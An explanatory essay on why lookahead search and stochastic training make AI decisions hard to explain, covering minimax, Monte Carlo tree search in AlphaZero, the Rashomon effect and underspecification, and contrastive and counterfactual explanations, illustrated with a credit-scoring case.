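# Why search and stochastic training make AI behaviour hard to explain, and whether explanations fitted to users help

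## What does it mean to understand an AI system's behaviour?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science concerned with giving people usable accounts of why an AI system produced a given output. Researchers first worked on the problem decades ago, for expert systems that ran on hand-written rules. Interest returned in the 2010s, as systems whose rules no person had written came into use for scoring borrowers and advising courts on bail. The problem is difficult partly for technical reasons and partly because "explain this decision" can mean several different requests, as a single loan refusal can show.

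In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever imagine that Lucie applies online for a mortgage and her bank refuses because a system called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. The bank can tell her that the score measures creditworthiness and that 550 is very poor. It can also show her a diagram of the system, describe how programmers built it, and let her watch the arithmetic run on her own file. These explanations are true but don't help Lucie, because she wants to know whether her score was low because of her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can tell her almost nothing about that.

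Full disclosure is no use to Lucie because of how SmartCredit is built. A model here is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into an output. Lucie's inputs are about 100,000 whole numbers, including her income, her number of Twitter followers and the number of commercial posts she has "liked". The output is one number between 1 and 1,000. The model's parameters are numbers that set how much each quantity counts in the calculation. SmartCredit is a neural network, so its calculation runs through layers of small units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer, weighted by the strength of the connections, applies a mathematical function and passes the result on. Ten layers of 128 units give about 150,000 connections, each with its own weight.

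An automatic procedure set those weights, without anyone choosing them. The programmers ran the network on millions of old cases that human credit assessors had scored, and measured how far each output fell from the assessor's score. The procedure then adjusted the weights slightly to shrink the gap, over and over. With different training data, the same network could have ended up predicting people's favourite films. When Lucie points to a unit in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means about her, the bank answers that the number means nothing by itself.

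In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) trace behaviour that people cannot follow to two techniques. One is lookahead search, in which a program chooses an action by exploring the sequences of actions and outcomes that could follow it, as game-playing programs and robot planners do. The other is stochastic optimisation, the repeated small adjustment of weights that produced SmartCredit, applied to huge networks and datasets with randomly chosen examples at each step. Weld and Bansal call much of the resulting behaviour "alien", meaning that it can fail in ways nobody expects. They give the example of an image recogniser that labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to see. Search can also fail unexpectedly, even when mathematicians can prove that a planning program finds the best plan,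 because the proof relies on an accurate description of the world and the program's description is usually approximate.

Weld and Bansal want AI systems to be intelligible for reasons that range from debugging to legal liability, and they describe two ways to achieve this. A designer can use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a weighted sum of a few well-understood quantities, though it may be less accurate. Or the designer can keep the unreadable system and build a simpler model afterwards to explain it, which is called a post-hoc explanation. This approach works with whatever system currently performs best, but the simpler model necessarily differs from that system, and the reader cannot easily tell whether it leaves out something important. Weld and Bansal propose to address this problem by letting people keep asking questions.

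### Computing the output, or predicting a change

Both routes need a standard of success, and the older candidate is simulatability. In the strict version that Zachary Lipton set out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a person should be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. He also notes that a large model can take little work to run. For example, a decision tree with 1,024 end points is far too large to take in at once, but if it is balanced, any single case passes through only ten yes-or-no questions. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) proposes that the most an ordinary person can simulate is a linear regression on two variables or a decision tree two questions deep.

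Weld and Bansal prefer a different test, in which a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to one of its inputs would change its output, and can reliably modify that response. They draw on a common philosophical view that saying C caused E means comparing what happened with a case in which C was absent. On that view, someone who understands a system should be able to answer "what if?" questions about it. Anyone who can simulate a model can also pass this test, by running the calculation twice and comparing the results, but a person can pass it without being able to simulate the model.

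Suppose a model judges whether film reviews are favourable. It holds one weight for each of 20,000 words, positive for words that lean towards praise and negative for words that lean towards complaint, and it computes

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where $b$ is a constant, $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the word occurs in the review and 0 if it does not. A score above zero counts as favourable. Few people would work out $s$ for a long review by hand, since that means looking up several hundred weights and adding them, and nobody could hold all 20,000 in mind. But ask what would have happened if the word "dreadful" had been missing. Its $x$ drops from 1 to 0, every other term stays where it was, and the score changes by exactly the weight of that word. If the weight is −2.1, the score rises by 2.1. Replace "dreadful" with "slow", at −0.6, and the score rises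 by 1.5. One or two look-ups settle the matter, and they would settle it just as well with a million words in the vocabulary. The control half of the definition comes cheaply too: someone who thinks a word should not count can set its weight to zero.

Whether a change in the score flips the verdict depends on the original score. If the model converts its score to a probability in the standard way, the same rise of 1.5 takes one review from 50% favourable to about 82% and another from 99% to 99.8%. So the person also needs to see the original output, which most systems display.

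*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a separate term, decomposable, for models whose parts a person can analyse one at a time, even when the whole is complex. The review model is decomposable but not simulatable, and SmartCredit is neither. In SmartCredit, the effect of raising Lucie's income passes through every layer and depends on the rest of her file, so a person can't read it from a single weight.

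### Why this rather than that

A person who asks "what if?" usually has a particular alternative outcome in mind, called the foil. Weld and Bansal imagine a system that labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and a user who asks why. "Because it is blue" is a fair answer if the user was wondering why the label was not some other bird, such as a chickadee. If the user was wondering why the label was not denim trousers, the answer should mention wings and a beak, since denim is also blue.

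The idea came to AI largely through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. Its first finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative, called the foil, unspoken. An answer should cite a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, a rule Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Miller's example is an imaginary classifier of arthropods. Spiders have eight legs and beetles have six, so the leg count answers "why a spider rather than a beetle?" Flies also have six legs, but they have five eyes and beetles have two, so the eye count answers "why a fly rather than a beetle?" Neither answer needs a full list of what makes something a spider or a fly, so contrastive questions are easier to answer than open ones, provided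 that the system can find out what the foil is.

Lucie could have several foils in mind. She might be asking why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, why it refused her but accepted a colleague, or why it refused her this year after accepting her last year. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller reports, call these contrasts within an object, between objects and across time. They also deny that every why-question has a foil, arguing that some people ask out of curiosity and want the uninterrupted chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites another objection from the philosopher Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle contrast without a new theory. Neither objection weakens the practical advice much, because a designer needs only the weaker claim that people often have a foil and that an answer aimed at the wrong one will not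 satisfy them.

Even with the foil fixed, there are usually far more causes than anyone wants to hear. For one short story about a fatal car crash, a psychologist drew up a causal chain of more than 20 events and 30 causes. People asked to explain such an event name one or two. Miller's review collects the habits behind the choice:

- People favour the abnormal. A faulty seal explains why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, and oxygen in the atmosphere does not, although the explosion needed both, because oxygen is present at every launch.
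- They favour deliberate acts. When ice on a road caused an accident, participants in one experiment thought it a better explanation that someone had sprayed the road on purpose than that someone had spilt water there, and rated a storm lowest.
- They favour causes that the event could not have done without over causes that were merely enough to bring it about.
- Statistics alone leave them cold. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class did too.

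Most of this evidence comes from stories about people and accidents. To apply it to machines, Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in the same terms. That is plausible as a claim about what people will find satisfying, but a satisfying explanation may not identify what determined the score. For example, the late payments may be the most abnormal thing in Lucie's file, while most of her score of 550 comes from something ordinary.

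In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), the psychologist Lombrozo ran four experiments on how far the explanations people find satisfying can differ from the true ones. Students diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. With no information on how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation, which is sensible. Lombrozo then told a new group of 144 how many aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers. When the pair of diseases was ten times likelier than the single one, 39% still chose the single one. Across all the conditions, the students behaved roughly like someone who weighs the evidence properly but starts out believing the simpler explanation is four times as likely.

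The preference also distorted their memory for facts. In a version where students watched cases go by on a screen, the single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the pair was twice as likely, students who had still chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 8%.

When the pair of diseases was one and a half times as likely as the single disease, 61% of participants chose the single disease if they had to combine the probabilities themselves, but 17% did when Lombrozo stated how many aliens had both diseases. The groups were small (18 students in each condition of the main experiment), and the illnesses were invented. The preference also varies with how the causes are arranged. Liquin and Lombrozo (2019), in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, tested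 544 adults and found it strong when two separate effects needed explaining, modest when two causes had to combine to produce a single effect, and reversed under a third arrangement. Still, anyone who judges explanations of an AI system by how satisfying people find them should expect to favour some that are short and wrong.

### Kinds of explanation and how to test them

Lucie is asking for a local explanation, an account of one decision. A global explanation would describe how SmartCredit behaves as a whole, such as how its scores vary with income across all applicants. Weld and Bansal compare a local explanation to a doctor explaining one patient's diagnosis without teaching everything she knows about medicine.

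Local explanations come in two common forms. Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. Lucie might read that late payments lowered her score by 80 points and her income lowered it by 45. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as that Lucie would have scored 620 if her income had been £6,000 higher. It includes a foil, the outcome she would have had instead, but it is not yet advice. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from algorithmic recourse, which looks for the least burdensome set of actions a person could take and accounts for how one quantity affects another. A better-paid job would raise Lucie's income but reset her length of employment, which might lower her score.

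Any of these can be wrong about the system. Faithfulness, which some researchers call fidelity or correctness, is how closely an explanation matches what caused the output. An unfaithful explanation may still be a good justification, a word Miller reserves for reasons why a decision is good, whatever process led to it. If the bank tells Lucie that people with late payments default more often, that may be true and a fair ground for refusing her, even if it played no part in producing the 550.

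Since satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding, researchers test people with tasks. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, the explanation and the output, and says how the input would have to change for the model to give some other output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses a variant of the second, in which the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output.

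People can often guess a model's behaviour with no explanation at all, so a raw success rate shows little. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the comparison that is needed. Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for the model's output, $x_{\rm cf}$ for the changed input and $e$ for the explanation. The predictor $P$ guesses the new output twice:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\rm cf}) \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\rm cf})$$

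The only difference between the two guesses is the explanation, $e$. If 70% of the first guesses and 74% of the second are right, the explanation has raised accuracy by four percentage points, however good it looked. Forward simulation tests simulatability with the help of an explanation. The counterfactual tasks come closer to what Weld and Bansal mean by intelligibility, but only to the first half of it, because neither task involves correcting the model.

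## Why are decisions found by lookahead search hard to follow?

A chess program that uses lookahead search tries a move on an internal copy of the board, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those replies, and picks a first move by comparing where the branches lead. These branching positions form a search tree. The program need not contain any rule such as "castle early". Programmers wrote every step of the procedure and can describe it in a page, but someone who understands it completely may still not know why it produced a particular move. This difficulty differs from the one Lucie's bank had with SmartCredit, whose weights nobody chose.

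### Minimax and the missing refutation

The oldest method is minimax. Suppose a program playing White can push a pawn or capture a knight, and it looks ahead one move by each player. It scores every final position, with higher numbers better for White. If White pushes, Black's three replies lead to scores of 3, 5 and 2. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the push is worth 2. If White captures, the replies lead to 1, 7 and 6, so the capture is worth 1, and the program pushes. A deeper search works backwards from the final positions in the same way, taking the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's.

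Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision by examining fewer positions. Once the program has scored the push at 2, it examines the capture and finds that Black's first reply holds White to 1. The other two replies can't make the capture worth more than 1, so the program skips them. In a longer search, it tracks alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score to which Black can already hold White. It abandons a branch as soon as alpha equals or exceeds beta.

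Because of this shortcut, the search record shows that the capture was worse than the push, but not how much worse. The program stopped evaluating the capture after calculating that it was worth at most 1. Different replies in the skipped branches could have made it worth −9 without changing how the search ran.

The savings are enormous. A chess position offers about 35 moves on average, so eight half-moves produce $35^8$, or about 2.25 trillion, lines of play. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, start from a formula by Knuth and Moore for the fewest lines that any such search must examine, given $w$ moves in every position and a depth of $d$ half-moves:

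$$w^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + w^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For 35 moves and eight half-moves, the minimum is 3,001,249, a little over a millionth of the full tree. A program reaches this minimum only if it always tries the best move first, but good programs come close. Plaat and colleagues tested tournament chess, checkers and Othello programs. They found that in deeply searched positions where a branch could be cut, the first move tried was enough to cut it more than 90% of the time.

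The formula also shows how long a complete reason would be. Suppose White claims that a move wins within eight half-moves. White needs only one good move at each turn but must have an answer to all 35 of Black's replies at each of Black's four turns. That makes $35^4$, or about 1.5 million, lines. The other half of the 3 million shows that White had nothing better. The full reason the move wins is that none of the first 1.5 million lines refutes it. Each line covers only one way Black might have escaped, so no single line explains the win.

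A chess teacher would explain the same move by saying that it pins Black's knight. That might fairly summarize many of the lines, but one overlooked reply could ruin the move even if the knight stayed pinned.

Asking about a particular foil makes the answer much shorter. If someone accepts the value of the chosen move and asks only why the program rejected the capture, the answer needs one good Black reply at each turn, against everything White could try after the capture. That is $35^3$, or about 43,000 lines, which is still far too many to read. The refutation in the record also may not be the easiest one to understand because, as Plaat and colleagues point out, alpha-beta stops at the first reply that cuts the branch. That reply might lead through quiet moves to a small positional advantage, while an untried one would have won a queen with a series of checks.

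Making the scores readable doesn't make the decisions easy to follow either. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, describes the scoring function of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a weighted sum with 8,150 parameters, which engineers and chess experts adjusted by hand. A typical function of this kind counts a pawn as 1 point, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then adds terms for factors such as the king's safety. Anyone can look up what such a function adds for a rook, just as they could look up the weight of "dreadful" in the film-review model.

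But the score applies to positions many moves away. If someone shifts one pawn on the actual board, every position in the tree changes, so some captures stop working and others become possible. To learn whether Deep Blue would still choose the same move, a person would have to run the search again. So a system's choice of moves can fail Weld and Bansal's "what if?" test even when its scoring of each position passes.

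### Perfect play with no stated reason

Chess endgame tablebases are a good test of whether exact knowledge makes decisions clearer because, unlike scores such as Deep Blue's, they contain no estimates. A tablebase stores the correct result for every position with a small number of pieces. Its builders start from all the checkmates and work backwards. They mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position already marked as lost for the opponent, and as lost if every available move leads to a position that the opponent wins. They repeat this until nothing changes, and the remaining unmarked positions are draws.

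Deep Blue used tables by Ken Thompson and Lewis Stiller that covered every position with five pieces and some with six. Igami estimates that storing all five-piece endings takes about 7 gigabytes and all six-piece endings 1.2 terabytes.

A program with the right table plays these endings perfectly. If someone asks why the king should step left rather than right, the table might show that left wins in 30 moves and right only draws. Anyone can check this by following the entries. But the table contains no plan, and the answer doesn't help a player with the next position, where the king might need to step right. Even when every entry is certain, the play is hard to follow because the table is so large and the reasons are scattered across its entries.

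In the early 1980s, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI who studied chess endgames, described this problem with his idea of a "human window". A program can look up its answers or calculate them, and the window covers programs that do a moderate amount of both, as people do. A tablebase relies almost entirely on storage, and a deep brute-force search almost entirely on calculation. Both fall outside the window, because nobody could memorise the table or carry out the search in their head. Michie wanted programs to stay inside the window by expressing their knowledge as rules few enough for people to remember and short enough for them to apply.

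### Averages in place of arguments

Alpha-beta search needs a rule for scoring unfinished positions, and nobody could write a good one for the board game Go. Igami observes that even professional players describe strong positions in phrases too vague to program. Monte Carlo tree search instead scores a position by finishing the game many times with random moves and counting the wins. It concentrates on promising branches, so it searches them more deeply than others.

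AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It keeps the tree but replaces the random games with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, called the prior, which works as a first guess at what to play, and an estimate of how the game will end (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

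The search then consists of many short trips through the tree, called simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation into four phases:

1. In selection, the program starts from the current position and follows the tree downwards, using a fixed rule to pick a move at each step, until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. In expansion, it adds that position to the tree, with a prior for each move.
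3. In evaluation, the network estimates the value of the new position.
4. In backup, the program returns along the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it and includes the new estimate in each move's average value.

The rule in the selection phase gives every available move a score. In the form that appears in *AlphaDDA* (2021), a paper on adjusting AlphaZero's playing strength, the score is

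$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is its prior, $n$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $N$ is the number that have passed through the position. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours exploration. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rated highly before the search, and it shrinks as the program visits them. After the last simulation, the program plays the most-visited move.

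Suppose $c$ is 1, 100 simulations have passed through the current position, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $n$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.3 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

The next simulation will try B, which has the highest selection score. If time runs out first, the program will play A, because A has the most visits, with 80 of the 100 simulations so far. A had a head start because the network gave it a prior of 0.6 before the search began. It would be false to tell someone that the program played A because it rated A best, since B has a higher average value as well as a higher selection score.

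Playing the most-visited move is a good policy because an average of a few evaluations can change a lot with one more. B's average depends on only five evaluations, and a sixth with a value of 0.10 would lower it from 0.55 to below 0.48, while the same result would lower A's average by less than 0.01. This supports the general policy but doesn't show that A is the better move on this board.

The choice can also depend on how long the program ran. If B's average stayed at 0.55, the rule would assign each of the next 15 simulations to B. B would then have 20 visits to A's 80, so the program would still play A. With a much longer search, B might overtake A. A complete explanation of the decision would therefore have to mention the time limit, which has nothing to do with how good either move is.

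Users often see only the search's final choice, or its visit counts and values. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that these numbers do not directly explain why the search chose one action, why it rejected the others, or what might have happened otherwise. Their work is part of a line of research that tries to answer such questions from search records, but these records have a limitation that minimax trees don't.

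In minimax, one good reply by the opponent is enough to refute a move, whereas the average used in Monte Carlo search falls only gradually as the search samples that reply. For example, if Black has 20 replies to a move by White, of which 19 lose and one wins, the move is worth 0 to White under minimax because Black will play the winning reply. A Monte Carlo search that tries each reply once gives White an average of 0.95. The search then concentrates on Black's winning reply, and after 80 more simulations, all through that reply, the average has fallen to 0.19. Both averages depend on how often the search tried each reply as well as on the value of the position, so neither is what the move is worth.

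The discrepancy would disappear if the search had unlimited time, but programs stop long before that point. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, notes that this kind of search converges on the minimax value in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Averaging makes the programs stronger as well as harder to follow. A neural network's estimates contain errors, and Silver and colleagues suggest that these tend to cancel when the search averages over a large part of the tree. Minimax can instead pick out the position with the largest error and carry its score up to the first move. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, then a leading alpha-beta program. The result doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, since the two programs also scored positions differently.

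### What the network adds

AlphaZero also searches a far smaller tree than Stockfish. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, and they call the more selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". The smaller tree is still hard to explain, because a minute of search at that speed covers 4.8 million positions. The tree is small because the network supplies priors that steer the search away from most moves, and values that let it stop without playing a line to the end. Some of the reasons for a move are therefore in the network's weights rather than in the tree, where a person could at least follow a line and try another reply.

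Even experts can have this problem in their own game. Igami reports that Yoshiharu Habu, whom he calls the strongest shogi player in recent history, has said that he does not understand certain evaluation functions in shogi programs. An expert who follows a line of play to its last position may be unable to explain the score the program gives that position.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from chess. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the edge of the board, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to the back row. The paper prints part of the program's calculation, a main line of 15 half-moves with two other Black replies along the way. It ends with the words "White is better". That judgement is the network's estimate, and the calculation gives no further reason for it. The paper also explains the queen's retreat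 in terms a player could use, as the start of a regrouping of White's pieces on the other side of the board. The line of moves doesn't state such ideas, so the researchers worked on recovering them from inside the network.

The best-known case is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and the leading Go professional Lee Sedol. Schut and colleagues write that the move completely surprised the commentators and Lee, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. AlphaGo had all the features described above: a tree too large to read, averages over simulations, and networks that proposed moves and valued positions.

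Its developers had first trained one of those networks to predict the moves of strong human players, using 160,000 games from an online server. According to Igami, it predicted the human move about 56% of the time on games outside its training data. A move that no expert expected would probably have started with a low prior, so it must have gathered its visits because the positions that followed kept scoring well. This plausibly explains how the program came to play the move, but not what was good about those positions, which is what Lee Sedol would have wanted to know. Go players could study the game afterwards and find reasons for the move, but a convincing reason found that way is a justification in Miller's sense and need not match anything the program computed.

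### Correct searches with false premises

Programmers can write down the rules of chess and Go exactly, which gives programs for these games a great advantage over most planning systems. AlphaZero's search uses perfect knowledge of which moves are legal and what position each one leads to. A robot's planner needs a similar list of what each action does, called an action model, but writing one requires simplifying the world.

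For example, a hospital robot might carry medicines between two wards. Its action model records that the lobby route takes four minutes and the service corridor six. The planner searches all the routes and correctly proves from this model that the lobby is fastest. But cleaners are washing the lobby floor at the time, and the model contains nothing about wet floors, so the robot skids. Someone who checked every step of the search would find no mistake, because the mistake is in the action model.

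Weld and Bansal point out that statements of the goal are usually incomplete too, so even a formally correct plan may be disastrous. If the planner's only instruction is to minimise delivery time, for example, it may choose a route on which the robot blocks patients on stretchers. Weld and Bansal think a person could easily spot such a problem in a short plan. A nurse who reads "go through the lobby at six o'clock" may remember the cleaners. She is much less likely to notice the problem if the plan has 400 steps, or if the doubtful assumption served only to rule out an alternative, since that alternative won't appear in the plan.

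Even chess programs rely on assumptions that can fail. Deep Blue's search, as Igami describes it, assumed that the opponent scored positions with the same function and looked equally far ahead, which was not true of Kasparov. Stockfish used a shortcut called null-move pruning, which assumes that at least one legal move is better than passing. This is false in positions called zugzwang, where every legal move does harm, so Stockfish applied simple tests to avoid using the shortcut there. Plain alpha-beta pruning never changes the result of a search, but a shortcut like this can, and the missing refutation may be in a branch that the program wrongly skipped.

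People can inspect a written action model. The hospital robot may search millions of routes, but its list of actions might fill only a few pages, and a nurse could read the entry for the lobby and object to it. MuZero's search relies on a neural network that learned to predict the consequences of each action, rather than on rules supplied by its designers. The search starts from an internal state, a set of numbers that the network computes from what it observes. Every later state in the tree is also a set of numbers, so if a prediction is wrong, people have no written premise to correct.

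## Why does stochastic training produce models nobody can read?

MuZero's predictions and Lucie's credit score both come from numbers set by a training procedure called stochastic gradient descent. The procedure can be written on one line, and engineers know what every symbol in it does.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, which is a formula that turns a model's mistake into a number. For SmartCredit, the loss on one old case might be the squared gap between the network's score and the human assessor's. If the network outputs 600 and the assessor gave 550, the loss is 2,500. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Moving each weight a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. Working through millions of cases for every step would take too long, so the program draws a small random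 batch, averages the gradients over it, updates the weights and draws another:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $B$ is the batch, $\ell$ is the loss on one case, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$, whose correct answer is $y_i$. The step size $\eta$ is a small number the engineers pick.

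The loss doesn't measure whether a person can read the model, so two networks that give the same outputs have the same loss, however tangled their insides. If Lucie asks why the weight between two particular units is 0.37, the only answer is where that weight started and how thousands of batches changed it, with each change depending on the other weights at the time. The designers had reasons for choosing the layers, the training cases and the loss, but those reasons don't explain the value of any single weight. Designers can explicitly favour simplicity by adding a penalty for large or numerous weights, which sometimes produces a simpler model.

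### Two identical inputs

A model with two weights is enough to show how arbitrary the result can be. Suppose it predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and in every training case the two inputs are the same number, $x$, which is also the correct answer. With half the squared error as the loss,

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1x + w_2x - x)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2} = (w_1 + w_2 - 1)\,x^2$$

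Both weights get the same gradient, so every step moves them by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. Training stops when they add up to 1.

If training starts at (0.3, −0.1), the weights add up to 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. With a step size of 0.1, a case with $x = 1$ raises each weight by 0.08, to (0.38, −0.02). Further steps bring them to (0.7, 0.3), still 0.4 apart. By the same reasoning, a start at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1).

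Both models predict perfectly on the training data and on any new case where the inputs match. But if only $x_1$ rises by 1, the first model's prediction rises by 0.7 and the second's doesn't change. Suppose $x_1$ is the income on Lucie's tax return and $x_2$ is the income on her payslips, and the two agreed for every past customer. Lucie has started some freelance work, so her two figures differ. The first model relies mostly on the tax return and the second ignores it, but the bank's records fit both equally well.

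The order of the training cases affects only how quickly these weights settle, so the difference comes entirely from the starting point. Starting at (0, 0) would always give (0.5, 0.5), which is repeatable but no better supported by the data than the other solutions. One new case in which the two inputs differ would determine the weights. For example, if $x_1$ is 2, $x_2$ is 1 and the correct answer is 2, only the weights (1, 0) fit all the cases.

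### Many good models

Real data often contain near-duplicates, though exact duplicates are rare. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman considered predicting an outcome from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. He gave three made-up examples, with no variable common to all three. Each "tells a different story about which variables are important". He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He had also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

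The term Rashomon set now refers to all the models whose loss is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best. These models can have the same error rate but make their errors on different people, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measures it by ambiguity, the share of predictions that at least one competing model would change, and discrepancy, the largest share that switching to any single competitor would change. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of over 17% on COMPAS, a set of records about American defendants, with competitors up to 1% less accurate.

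Adding a second criterion may not narrow the choice to one model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* tried choosing the model whose accuracy differed least between African-American defendants and others, but 102 competing models were within 1% of the best on that measure too. The technique was for linear classifiers, whose weights anyone can look up, so a readable model can be just as arbitrary as an unreadable one.

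D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked what happens when such models are used outside the conditions in which they were tested. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.5 a day with a four-day illness gives a growth rate of 0.25, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.35 with a ten-day illness. Both fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 36%. In the paper's own fits,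 the predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude depending on the value of $D$ at which gradient descent starts.

In one of their main experiments, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a deep network that was then a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the damaged images. But the standard deviation varied a lot with the type of damage and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness.

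D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. They trained it from scratch five times, then trained each result further in 20 separate runs with different seeds, which gave 100 models for judging how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' judgements and people's ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these leanings and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. An engineer who checked only the usual accuracy figure would not have known how much gender stereotyping a model had picked up.

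This sort of failure is different from one that comes from the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any accurate model would tend to use them, as with the pneumonia model that learned from a misleading correlation, and retraining with a new seed wouldn't help. When a defect appears with some seeds but not others, the training data didn't determine whether the model would have it.

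### Do the explanations change too?

Two models that agree about Lucie might do so for different reasons. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested this by separating three kinds of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training cases, and dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. For each kind, they trained 100 networks while holding the other two fixed, then trained another 100 with all three varying. They used three datasets of tabulated measurements and two of small images. They then paired networks that had similar accuracy and gave the same answer for the same input, and compared which parts of the input four feature-attribution methods ranked highest for each network.

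On the tabulated data, changing the initial weights generally reduced both the overlap between explanations and the agreement between predictions more than changing the order of the cases or the dropout did. Varying all three gave much the same results as varying the initial weights alone. That fits the two-weight example, in which the starting point alone determined the result. On images the three kinds of randomness differed much less, but the experiment can't show why, because the image networks also had a different design.

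Predictions also varied between networks of similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, up to about half of the test images got different labels from at least two networks. An image counts towards that figure even if only one network out of 100 labels it differently, so the labels from any given pair of networks would differ far less often.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares attributions on the COMPAS data. Attributions from models of the same simple type, such as two decision trees trained on the same cases, had a correlation of 1.000, while those from neural networks had a correlation of only 0.552. The paper describes this as an unresolved complication for its thesis that the type of model decides the explanation.

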